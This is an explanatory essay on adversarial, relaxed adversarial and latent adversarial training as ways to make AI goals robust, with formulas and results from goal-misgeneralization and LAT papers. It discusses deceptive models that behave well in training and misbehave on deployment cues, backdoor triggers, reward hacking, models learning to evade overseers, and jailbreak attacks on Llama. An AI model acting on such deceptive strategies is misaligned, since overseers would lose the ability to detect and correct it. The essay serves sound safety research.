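# Can Adversarial and Latent Adversarial Training Make an AI's Goals Robust?

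## What it means to train a goal rather than a behavior

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models more reliable. An adversary, usually a program, searches for conditions in which a model does badly, and developers then train the model to do well in those conditions. The method developed in image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Some AI safety researchers hope it can also shape a capable system's goals, so that the system keeps pursuing the intended goal in situations its training never covered. Others expect it to correct behavior only in the situations the adversary finds, without changing the underlying goal.

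The usual illustration of the problem comes from a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated the levels with enough variety that the agent could not rely on memorized moves. The agent learned to play well. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still made its way competently through the level, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

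The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for collecting coins. The agent also had plenty of ability, but the goal did not carry over. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays capable in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

A failure of ability looks different. In slides on the same work, Langosco and colleagues give an example from the same game, where they corrupt the agent's view by changing the contrast. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the expert for a partner that always took the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that partner from one penalty to the next, although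 it could observe the penalties. It ended far below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. This is why safety researchers worry more about a skilled agent pursuing the wrong goal than about a failure of ability.

Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test, which compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a program takes in the new environment. The probability of that path is $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ if the program is pursuing some reward, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ if it is a device following fixed rules that serve no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the program earns little of the intended reward and yet, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The test gave the expected results on a small grid of squares. A program that walked reliably to where the target used to be was rated goal-directed with probability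 0.9999, and one that got lost when its starting square moved was rated at about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger systems, so in practice researchers propose a plausible goal and check whether the behavior fits it.

That check needs some care even in CoinRun, because coins often lie on the way to the right and an agent can get them without seeking them. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on the usual levels got the displaced coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could plausibly account for the difference.

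### Behavioral goals and internal goals

A model's "goal" can be behavioral or internal. Its behavioral goal is the objective its actions appear to serve. Its internal goal is whatever inside the model guides its choices and would explain its actions in new situations. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using only behavioral goals, and they say explicitly that the model need not represent a goal or want to pursue it.

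*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) drew the distinction early, but with a stricter definition of an internal goal. A model has a "mesa-objective" only if it searches through possible outputs or plans and picks those that score well by some criterion. The paper points out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so good results alone do not show that a system is optimizing for them. An internal goal in the broader sense does not require search, so a bundle of learned habits that reliably steers an agent to the right would count.

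In the CoinRun agent's training levels, "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "go right" all required the same moves. To distinguish the last two goals, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The agent also has a component called the critic, which estimates how much reward is coming and is used to train the component that chooses moves. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on these estimates. A single training run with a correct reward had therefore produced two unintended goals in two components of the same system, and watching the agent play the training levels would not have revealed either.

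"Go right" is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behavior as the intended one during training. A level with the coin somewhere in the middle is a distinguishing situation, where the two goals call for different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such levels "distinguishing levels" and checks that agents that do badly on them are pursuing the proxy rather than having lost their skill.

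The same behavior in training can be consistent with several goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if, under every distribution of situations used in training, both goals have the same set of optimal policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). Reward then carries no information about which of the two goals the model has acquired, and more training of the same kind doesn't change this. The paper proves that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralization.

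Something other than the reward has to determine which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect that agents will tend to learn proxies that rely on simpler features or are satisfied more often along the way. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the researchers meant "lines" or "yellow things", and the agent had no way to learn which from its training.

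Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents formed largely consistent preferences among objects that training had not required them to rank. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and color in small mazes, some of them on one object and then another, and then offered each agent pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all. A single score per object for each agent correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. These are toy mazes, but the result is a reason to take seriously the idea that training produces internal goals without specifying them.

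Language models show the same pattern. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always labeled A. On those questions, rewarding the correct answer was the same as rewarding the first position, and the model learned to pursue the first position.

All these systems lacked goal robustness. A model has this property if it keeps pursuing the intended goal in new situations and at higher levels of ability. Moving the coin tested only whether the agent kept the goal in a new situation, because the agent did not become more skillful.

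### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

If the trouble lies in situations that training left out, an obvious remedy is to go looking for them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this search its standard mathematical form, for image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Bigr]$$

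In this formula, the pair $(x,y)$ is a picture and its correct label, drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The adversary adds a change $\delta$ to the picture, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes it may make, such as all those that shift no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner "max" is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over the data. The outer "min" is the training itself, which adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ (the numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed) to make the average as small as possible.

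In practice the two halves alternate. The adversary starts from a random allowed change, computes which small step on each pixel would raise the loss, takes that step, and returns to the nearest allowed change if the step leaves $\mathcal{S}$. After several such steps, developers train the model on the altered picture with its correct label. The search may not find the true maximum. However, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and got very similar losses each time, which suggests that methods of this type are unlikely to find changes with a much higher loss. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best models correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small color photographs.

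With this formula, if the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no permitted attack will fool the model. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, and much of the dispute over goals is about what happens under those changes.

Adversarial training can target goals if the adversary chooses whole situations and the loss measures how badly the model serves the intended goal. In CoinRun, the adversary would move the coin, and a policy of always going right would start to lose points. Langosco and colleagues tried a version without an adversary and found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. But in a second experiment, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for the corner when the researchers scattered the cheese over a small region around it, and the agent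 still used location as a proxy until that region was quite large. A few situations that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal may not be enough to train the proxy away if following it adds little to the loss.

An adversary can intervene in a language model at more than one place. The model splits its input text into short pieces, called tokens, and turns each into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer combines information from different tokens and adjusts every list. The model uses the last layer's output to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations, also called its latent state. Unlike the weights, they are computed afresh for each text, and they hold the information the model has extracted from that text so far, such as the topic, the tone or whether a request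 looks harmful. An adversary can rewrite the prompt, which is the counterpart of altering a picture. A relaxed adversary can describe a bad situation without having to write the prompt that would cause it, and a latent adversary changes the activations directly. A reachable state is any input or internal state that the adversary can produce with the means it has.

### The two positions

On the optimistic view, training against a strong enough adversary changes what the model pursues. Training penalizes the model for following a proxy goal whenever the adversary finds a situation where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior. As the search widens, fewer proxies fit the training data, and those that do need more and more exceptions to match the intended behavior. Eventually the intended goal may be the simplest one that fits. The CoinRun agents that saw a few displaced coins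 roughly followed this pattern. They learned to pursue coins in general without practicing on every possible position.

Skeptics answer that such training only adds more conditions under which behavior is checked. The loss depends only on what the model does, so two internal goals that lead to the same actions in every reachable state receive the same loss. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes very different motives that could all produce the best-scoring behavior in training. A model might want reward for its own sake, follow a patchwork of habits that happened to score well, or be deceptive, behaving well in training because it expects this to serve a different goal later. These three models could act very differently once in use. Some situations also cannot be tested. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, argues that developers cannot safely give a powerful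 system a real chance to take control just to see what it does, and that they cannot yet produce other relevant inputs, such as proof that someone has cured cancer.

A model that serves the intended goal in every situation has a robust goal by definition, so an adversary that could reach every situation would settle the question. People disagree about how far good behavior extends beyond the situations the adversary can reach, and about whether those limits change as models improve. Soares (2022) argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities generalize further than alignment, because many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately, while nothing comparable pulls its objectives toward the ones its developers prefer. Others claim that alignment generalizes further, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews both positions.

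The two positions make different predictions on four points:

1. **Finding the distinguishing situations.** Moving the coin was easy because the researchers already suspected what the agent had learned. The optimistic view needs an adversary that can find such situations when nobody knows the proxy in advance.
2. **Removal or suppression.** Researchers can plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a particular cue is present in the input, and then test whether adversarial training erases it or merely keeps it out of sight.
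3. **Traits or refusals.** Training a model to turn down particular harmful requests may carry over less far than training a general trait such as honesty. If traits carry over well beyond the training situations, that favors the optimists.
4. **Rapid gains in ability.** Soares expects a "sharp left turn", a rapid gain in general ability during which a model's earlier alignment fails to carry over. A goal that held against every adversary beforehand might still give way when the model becomes able to do, and to think of, things that no adversary had tried.

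## The case for relaxed adversaries, which describe bad situations instead of producing them

No adversary can produce every situation during training, because some depend on future events or on information nobody has yet. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed that the adversary should only have to describe a situation in which the model behaves badly, while an overseer judges how likely the bad behavior is. Evan Hubinger, first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). He set out a design and the conditions it would have to meet, but did not train a model.

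Christiano and Hubinger start from the worst case. A classifier that mislabels one picture in a thousand is usually still useful, and its developers can retrain it. But a good average record is not enough for a much more capable system, which might do irreversible damage the first time it turned against the people running it, perhaps by disabling their means of correcting it.

### Acceptability

Nobody can train a model to be right every time, so Christiano asks for less. The model should do well on average, and it should *always* behave acceptably. A standard of acceptability has to meet two conditions:

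1. If a model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, its developers can be happy with it.
2. Requiring a model to always behave acceptably doesn't make a hard problem much harder.

A model can make an honest mistake, or do nothing of interest, and still behave acceptably. For example, a model that keeps a company's accounts behaves acceptably if it mistakenly puts an expense in the wrong column, but not if it hides the error from its overseer. Hubinger suggests non-deception as one possible standard for acceptable behavior. Others are corrigibility, which roughly means letting people correct the model or shut it down, and myopia, which means caring only about the task at hand and not about later consequences.

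Much of the hope depends on the second condition. Guaranteeing that a model always finds the best treatment for a patient would be about as hard as medicine itself. It could be much easier to guarantee that the model never lies about what it found, since a model that knows the answer needs little extra ability to report it.

Acceptability is also a weaker property than goal robustness. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was pursuing the wrong goal, but it didn't deceive anyone or resist correction, so it would count as acceptable. A model could therefore be acceptable in every situation and still have an unintended goal.

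The simplest way to get acceptable behavior is to penalize unacceptable behavior in ordinary training, and Hubinger expects any safe system to include something like this. There are three reasons to add an adversary as well. First, the penalty alone controls only the average rate of bad behavior, and only on inputs like those in training. Second, a model that plans may acquire an internal goal that leaves out acceptability, even though the loss included it. Third, a deceptive model would behave acceptably for as long as it believed training could still change it.

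### A failure that no search over inputs can find

Christiano uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public code-breaking contest, to illustrate what an ordinary adversary would miss. The number is the product of two primes that nobody has published. A computer could check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying them, but finding the pair is far beyond any publicly known method.

Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of a particular large number, and then behaves badly. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to write an input that triggers the failure, because it would have to factor the number first. Adversarial training would therefore never penalize the model for this failure. But someone may well publish the factors eventually, and a model in use at that point could come across them.

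The example is contrived, but a cue of this kind would be useful to a deceptive model. Such a model would misbehave only once training is over, and an input that its trainers could not have produced is strong evidence that it is. Many other cues are easier to recognize than to create. Hubinger mentions the date, which separates training from use fairly well if the training data contain a lot of text from the web. An adversary can type a false date but would struggle to invent a convincing year of future news to go with it. For some cues, nobody has even proved that a matching input exists. One example is a text for which SHA-512, a standard function that turns any text into a string of 512 bits, gives all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but without a proof, an adversary could not even show that the failure is possible.

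*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a later paper from the Alignment Research Center, puts the difficulty in more general terms. It describes a game between an attacker, who may plant a backdoor in a function, and a defender, who tries to detect it. If the attacker may choose the trigger, the defender can in general do no better than chance. The attacker finds two functions that agree on most inputs and picks an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Nothing in either function's ordinary behavior then shows which one is corrupted. Defense is possible only if something breaks this symmetry, and the paper breaks it by assuming that the trigger is random. The Center expects a deceptive model to differ in its internal reasoning, for example in its analysis of whether it is still in training, but this difference is much harder to formalize.

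Even without cryptography, searching harder has limits. Christiano imagines that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. The 20th would then take about 12 days and the 30th about 34 years. The world is far more varied than any training process, so it would eventually produce failures that the adversary had no time to find.

### Pseudo-inputs

A pseudo-input is a description of a set of possible inputs, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The adversary can write this without factoring anything. Nobody can then run the model on a matching input to see what happens, so the overseer has to work out the answer in some other way, mainly by examining the model itself. (Adam Jermyn later proposed a different adversary, the Surgeon, which changes the model's activations directly.)

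Christiano sets two requirements for pseudo-inputs. It must still be easy enough for the model to avoid behaving unacceptably on every one, and it must be easy for the adversary to find one on which the model does behave unacceptably, if any exists. More expressive descriptions help the adversary, but a sufficiently expressive one can make any model fail. For example, "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone" assumes the failure it is supposed to test for, so a good model would do no better on it than a bad one. Christiano would therefore allow descriptions of the form "an input that contains X" and exclude those that specify the model's reaction.

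Christiano argues that the adversary is at less of a disadvantage than it seems, even though it has to think of the cue and the model only has to recognize it. Training makes a network skillful only in the parts that do something on the training data. A competent betrayal would have to use those skills, so whatever determines whether the model cooperates or betrays is probably already running during training, checking for a condition that isn't met. An adversary that could see this check inside the model could read the cue from it, without having to guess what will happen in the future.

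This is the best reason to think a relaxed adversary could succeed where an ordinary one fails, but it has gaps. A model could carry out the check in a scrambled form, which could be hard to recognize because there is no efficient general method for telling whether two circuits compute the same function. There may also be no check to find, if the model would turn against its overseers only after having an idea it hasn't had yet.

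### Turning a description into a penalty

Hubinger's version estimates how likely each description is to come true, instead of using Christiano's rule about which descriptions to allow. Let $M$ be the model and $x$ an input that it might receive in deployment, written $x \sim \text{deploy}$. The statement $C(M,x)$ is true if $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$. A pseudo-input $\alpha$ is a test that an input either passes or fails, so $\alpha(x)$ might mean "$x$ contains the factors of RSA-2048".

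The overseer is an amplified version of the model, written $\text{Amp}(M)$. In the simplest case, this is a person who answers questions with the model's help, and the hope is that the two together are wiser than the model alone. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The adversary, which is $\text{Amp}(M)$ in one of its roles, examines the model and proposes a pseudo-input $\alpha$ on which it expects unacceptable behavior.
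2. $\text{Amp}(M)$ estimates how likely an input in use is to fit the description.
3. $\text{Amp}(M)$ estimates how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if an input does fit.
4. Training multiplies the two estimates and adds the product to the model's loss.

In symbols, with $P_M$ for the overseer's estimates and $\alpha = \text{Adv}(M)$ for the adversary's proposal, the penalty is

$$L_M = P_M\bigl(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\bigr)\cdot P_M\bigl(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x),\,x\sim\text{deploy}\bigr).$$

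A far-fetched description now does little harm, because the probability that an input fits it is close to zero. But this also makes the penalty tiny for rare cues. If only one input in a billion contains the factors of RSA-2048, the penalty is small even though the model may be almost certain to meet them at some point. Hubinger therefore offers an alternative that uses the probability that at least one of the inputs the model will meet fits the description. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that the factors will turn up at least once while the model is in use, and a 90% chance that the model will then misbehave. The penalty would be $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$, which is large enough for training to act on, and computing it doesn't require anyone to factor RSA-2048.

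The product is the probability that an input fits the description *and* the model misbehaves on it. It cannot exceed the overall probability of misbehavior, and it equals that probability when the description covers every failure. The adversary could reach this maximum by proposing "any input on which $M$ is unacceptable", but the overseer would then have to find the failures unaided. A specific description, such as the one about RSA-2048, gives the overseer something to check against the model's workings. Developers can also train the adversary by rewarding it for descriptions that raise the penalty.

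The overseer's second estimate is harder because it concerns inputs the overseer may never see. Hubinger gives two reasons to think it is still feasible. First, a cue that the model has no information about, or cannot test for, should not affect its behavior, so the overseer only needs to consider cues that can. Second, the overseer is an amplified version of the model, so it should have whatever information the model has about those cues.

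That second reason also points to a weakness, because the model helps oversee itself and might give bad help if it has turned against its overseers. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem. One possible remedy is to use an older version of the model that developers still trust. If that version can reliably judge its successors for a certain number of training steps, developers can use it before that limit to search back for the point where unacceptable behavior first appeared, then retrain from just before that point. This works only if the model cannot learn to fool the older version between two inspections.

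### How much a clean training record is worth

The calculation is easiest for a model that has no cue at all and misbehaves at random. Suppose it behaves acceptably with the same probability $p$ at every step, in training and in use, and each step is independent of the others. Before training, every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the model then behaves acceptably for $m$ training steps, high values of $p$ become more likely, and the probability density becomes $(m+1)p^m$. The chance that the next $n$ steps in use are all acceptable is

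$$\int_0^1 (m+1)\,p^m\,p^n\,dp = \frac{m+1}{m+n+1},$$

so the chance of at least one failure is

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

With a million acceptable training steps and 10,000 steps in use, the risk is about 1%. If the model takes as many steps in use as it did in training, the risk is about 50%. Getting the risk over 10,000 steps down to one in a million would take about ten billion acceptable training steps. The starting assumption is pessimistic because it treats a model that fails half the time as just as likely as one that almost never fails. A more realistic assumption would give lower figures.

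The risk is also much lower if a single failure is survivable. Under the same assumptions, the chance of two or more failures is $n(n-1)/[(m+n)(m+n+1)]$, or about 1 in 10,000 in the first example. Hubinger's numerical estimates follow roughly this pattern, and are much lower still if disaster takes several failures in a row. Developers can therefore reduce the risk a great deal if they can notice a first bad act and stop the system.

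A deceptive model that could not tell training from use would gain little. Its best plan would be to misbehave at random, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to misbehave at least once afterward. It would choose $p$ to maximize $p^m(1-p^n)$, which gives $p^n = m/(m+n)$. Its chance of misbehaving in use, after surviving training, would then be $n/(m+n)$. In the first example, this is again about 1%. The model would misbehave about once in a million steps and have only a 37% chance of getting through training without doing so.

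All these results assume that $p$ is the same in training and in use. A model that can tell the two apart has a separate $p$ for each, and the training record is evidence only about the one in training. The calculation for use therefore has $m = 0$, and the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 steps is $n/(n+1)$, or 99.99%. That figure reflects only the pessimistic starting assumption, because the million good steps no longer count.

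Hiding every difference between training and use would be very hard, especially from a model that tries to detect one. Even if developers managed it, the model might misbehave only on the inputs that mattered most for its goals. The overall failure rate would then be as low as the formula gives, but the failures would occur where they did the most damage.

### Other hard cases

A model may also be honest only because it hasn't yet worked out that deception would serve its goal. It might do so with more time to think or more information about its circumstances. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls this suboptimality alignment. A simple inspection would miss it, because the model contains no plan to deceive and no cue for the adversary to find. The overseer would have to judge what the model would conclude in every situation it could meet, including ones that other AI systems might create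 to make the model deceptive.

Another case is a model that has learned to search or learn within its own computations. Even if the model has the intended goal, the overseer's guarantee about it may not extend to new strategies it develops while solving a problem. A deceptive model could also use the search to misbehave, by favoring strategies that share its own goal over those that reduce the loss.

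A model might use its own version of the acceptability test to guide its behavior. This could help keep its behavior acceptable, but a hostile model could use the same knowledge to work out which bad acts the overseer would miss. Hubinger suggests giving the overseer access to the model's training history, which could help show how the model acquired the test and what it uses the test for.

### Looking inside the model

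Hubinger concludes from all these cases that the scheme depends on transparency, the ability to see how a model works on the inside. Without it, the overseer has nothing to base its estimate on when nobody can produce the input.

The main obstacle may be verifying good models rather than catching bad ones. The overseer should be uncertain by default, so that it penalizes any model it can't understand. A deceptive model would escape the penalty only if the overseer became confident in it, and the same is true of a good model. There must therefore be some model that is acceptable, capable, not too hard to find, and understandable enough for the overseer to be confident in it. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition, and if no capable model can meet it, the overseer will penalize good and bad models alike.

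The overseer would need to learn from inside the model: what information the model has about the world, including information that doesn't show in its answers; which factors its decisions depend on most; and what it would do in situations that nobody can set up. If the model searches among possible plans, the overseer would also need to learn the objective of that search.

This last item concerns the model's goals rather than its actions. An ordinary adversary can only compare what a model does with what it should do, so it doesn't address the skeptics' objection that two different goals can produce the same actions. An overseer that could read the objective directly would have evidence to tell those goals apart, and could penalize two models differently even if they behaved identically on every training input. Langosco and colleagues did something similar on a very small scale when they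 read the CoinRun critic's estimates. But the critic outputs a single number with a known purpose, and a large model's goal may not be represented in a form that is so easy to find and read.

Hubinger sketches how developers might build a model whose objective an overseer could verify. The model would have separate parts for its picture of the world, its search procedure and its objective. Developers would inspect each part to check that it contained only what it should, and reward the model in training for staying easy to inspect. The overseer could then confirm that the objective was the intended one and that the other parts favored no particular set of values. This plan depends on the conjecture that the most capable models will be systematic planners whose parts can be cleanly separated. If that is wrong, Hubinger's alternative is to train a model that only predicts the world and has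 no objective, and let people use its knowledge to make decisions. It is not yet known whether such a system could compete with one that acts for itself.

Hubinger kept to this view in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), which describes powerful tools for seeing what models are doing *during* training as a feature of every future in which he could feel good about humanity's chances. Carlsmith also treats the opacity of AI systems as a serious obstacle, but he expects more from careful study of their behavior than Hubinger does, especially once AI systems can do much of that work. If Hubinger is right, a relaxed adversary is only as good as the tools for reading the model, and describing more situations will not make up for poor tools.

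### Learning to look acceptable

Once the overseer's verdict is part of the loss, training rewards whatever improves the verdict. A reader of Hubinger's work on acceptability objected that training could make the model acceptable, but might instead produce one that only appears so, whose bad behavior would be harder to detect than if nobody had trained on the verdict. Christiano had a related worry that if developers keep using transparency tools to find failures and train them away, they may remove the failures they can understand and leave the ones they can't.

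Hubinger agrees that this is one of the main concerns, but replies that the test only has to work before a model becomes deceptive. At that stage, the model is not trying to fool anyone, and the danger is overfitting, where a model does well on a test without having the quality it measures. Hubinger thinks that problem is solvable. The test should also look for something easier to verify than the absence of deception, and the leading candidate is myopia, which means caring only about the current task. A myopic model has no reason to behave well now for the sake of a goal it could pursue later. It would have to stop being myopic before it became deceptive, and the overseer could catch it at that point.

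With this reply, the method is meant to prevent deception and no longer to cure it. Hubinger expects training to fail on a model that is already deceptive but bad at hiding it, because the easiest way to improve the overseer's verdict may be to hide the deception better. *Sleeper Agents* reports something similar for ordinary adversarial training, which can teach models with planted backdoors to recognize their triggers more accurately.

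Prevention requires that the model not be deceptive at the start, that it never go from acceptable to deceptive faster than the overseer can inspect it, and that training push it back toward acceptability whenever it is unacceptable but not yet deceptive. Hubinger warns that the second condition could fail unnoticed as models improve. Early in training, a model that starts to deceive does it clumsily, and the overseer catches it. A more capable model might hide its deception well from the start, so catching deception early in training could give the overseer false confidence.

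The argument also depends on the model being safe at the start. A network with random weights is very unlikely to be deceptive, since it knows nothing about its training. But developers usually train language models on huge amounts of text before training them to behave well, and Hubinger says that in this case the model might not start out safe. To rely on the argument, developers would have to apply the test while the model was first acquiring its abilities, or have some other reason to believe that it didn't learn to deceive during that stage.

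## The case for perturbing the model's internal activations

Hubinger's scheme needs an overseer that can look inside a model and estimate what it would do on inputs nobody can produce. In *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022), Adam Jermyn proposed a more direct method, which he calls latent adversarial training (LAT) and describes as a form of relaxed adversarial training. The adversary changes the model's activations, and running the rest of the network then shows what the model does, so nobody has to write the input or predict the response.

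### The Agent and the Surgeon

In this design, the Agent is the model in training and the Surgeon is its adversary. In each round, the Agent processes an input and computes its activations and output. The Surgeon then searches for an edit to the activations, such as adding 5 to one neuron's activation, that would make the Agent do badly. It can calculate how the loss would change with each activation and edit the ones that affect it most, or try random edits and keep those that make the Agent do worse. Training then adjusts the Agent's weights so that it does better with the edit in place.

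The advantage is clearest when a model has a hidden trigger for misbehavior. For example, a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 must detect them, presumably in its activations. The Surgeon can set those activations as though the factors were there, without knowing what the factors are. It doesn't need to identify the trigger, as long as activating it raises the loss. The Agent then misbehaves on an ordinary input during training, which can correct the behavior. Jermyn compares such edits to intrusive thoughts, because the Surgeon can insert the idea of hurting people while the Agent processes a harmless input, and the Agent learns not to act on it.

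Running the edited network measures the misbehavior that Hubinger's overseer could only estimate. But Hubinger's penalty also includes an estimate of how likely the situation is to arise, and LAT has no real counterpart to that. LAT only limits the size of the edit, so it gives full weight to any edit within the limit and none to larger ones, regardless of how likely either is in use.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

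Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, put the idea in the min-max form that Mądry and colleagues used for pictures. They cut the network at one layer. The part before the cut, $f$, turns an input $x$ into activations $f(x)$, and the remainder, $g$, turns those activations into an output. The adversary adds a change $\delta$ at the cut:

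$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\; L\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

Here $y_i$ is the right output for input $x_i$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of $\delta_i$, which researchers usually measure by the L2 norm (square every number in $\delta_i$, add up the squares and take the square root). The adversary chooses a new $\delta_i$ for each example. The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is that the perturbation is applied to the model's internal activations instead of its input.

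This version is untargeted, because the adversary only has to push the model away from the right output. If a chatbot should refuse a dangerous request, the adversary succeeds by making it produce anything other than a refusal, including gibberish. Training the chatbot not to produce gibberish does little to stop someone who wants the dangerous answer.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore gave the adversary a target. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a good response $c$ and a bad response $r$. Let $P_\delta$ be the probability that the model gives a response when $\delta$ is in place. The adversary chooses $\delta$ to minimize

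$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\delta(r) - \log\bigl(1-P_\delta(c)\bigr),$$

which makes the bad response likely and the good one unlikely. The model then trains on the same expression with the two responses swapped:

$$L_{\text{defense}} = -\log P_\delta(c) - \log\bigl(1-P_\delta(r)\bigr).$$

Suppose the attack gives the bad response a probability of 0.8 and the good one 0.1. The defense loss is then $-\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.2 \approx 3.9$. If training brings these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.9 under the same attack, the loss falls to about 0.16.

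A model could also reduce this loss by refusing everything. Sheshadri and colleagues prevent this with a third term, which they calculate on harmless prompts without $\delta$. This term either trains the model on helpful answers or penalizes it for moving away from the original model's predictions. The second option generally worked better.

In tests on Llama 3, Meta's open-weight language model, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks. It did much worse when the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's answer, or used a computer search to find a string of tokens that made the model stop refusing.

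### One training step

A single step of targeted LAT goes as follows:

1. Training draws a batch of prompts, each with a good and a bad response, and runs the prompts through the model up to the layers that the adversary may change.
2. The adversary starts with a small change $\delta$ at each of these layers and improves it by the same kind of stepwise search as for pictures, here reducing the attack loss while staying within the budget. It often takes eight of these inner steps.
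3. Training holds $\delta$ fixed, computes the defense loss, adds the loss on harmless prompts, and updates the weights to reduce the total.
4. Training discards $\delta$ and draws a new batch.

The adversary changes activations only at the prompt tokens, because the adversary and the model are optimized toward different responses.

Researchers differ on which layers to perturb. Casper and colleagues perturbed one fairly early layer, the 3rd of 24 in a text classifier and the 4th of 32 in Llama 2. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results by perturbing four layers spread through the network. For Llama 2, they chose layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own budget. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar method, which perturbs four layers at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the network's depth, with an L2 budget of 2.0 and eight inner steps.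 Training takes only 60 rounds, with two weight updates in each. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, ran LAT at a single layer with budgets between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the model. They also took eight inner steps, each a fifth of the budget.

These budgets have no obvious meaning outside the model and layer researchers chose them for. A change of one unit to a pixel is easy to picture, but a change of 2.0 to a layer's activations could be trivial or drastic. Casper and colleagues say they know of no principled way to set the budget. Researchers generally try several values and keep the one that works best.

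### Why a nearby internal change might stand for a distant input

LAT edits a model's activations during training to stand in for inputs that developers have not foreseen. Nobody expects an attacker to make such edits once the model is in use, so the case for LAT depends on how well the edits represent those inputs.

Casper and colleagues start from the size of the input space. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about $10^{94}$ different 20-token prompts, and most of the differences between them don't matter for any task. As a network processes its input, it builds a more compressed and abstract representation of what does matter. Someone might ask for bomb-making instructions in English, in Spanish or as a line for a character in a play. The three texts share few tokens, but a model that understands all of them may represent the request similarly. *Efficient Safety Alignment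 of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) gives the same reason for expecting LAT to produce more lasting changes than training on altered inputs.

The formula makes the argument precise. Let $x$ be an ordinary training prompt and $x'$ a prompt of the same length that triggers a failure nobody has found. Suppose both call for the same response, and that

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le\epsilon.$$

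The adversary can then choose $\delta = f(x')-f(x)$. The rest of the network receives exactly the activations that $x'$ would have produced, so the model fails just as it would on $x'$. If training makes the model behave well under every $\delta$ within the budget, the model will also behave well on $x'$. This holds however different the two texts are, and whether or not anyone could have written $x'$.

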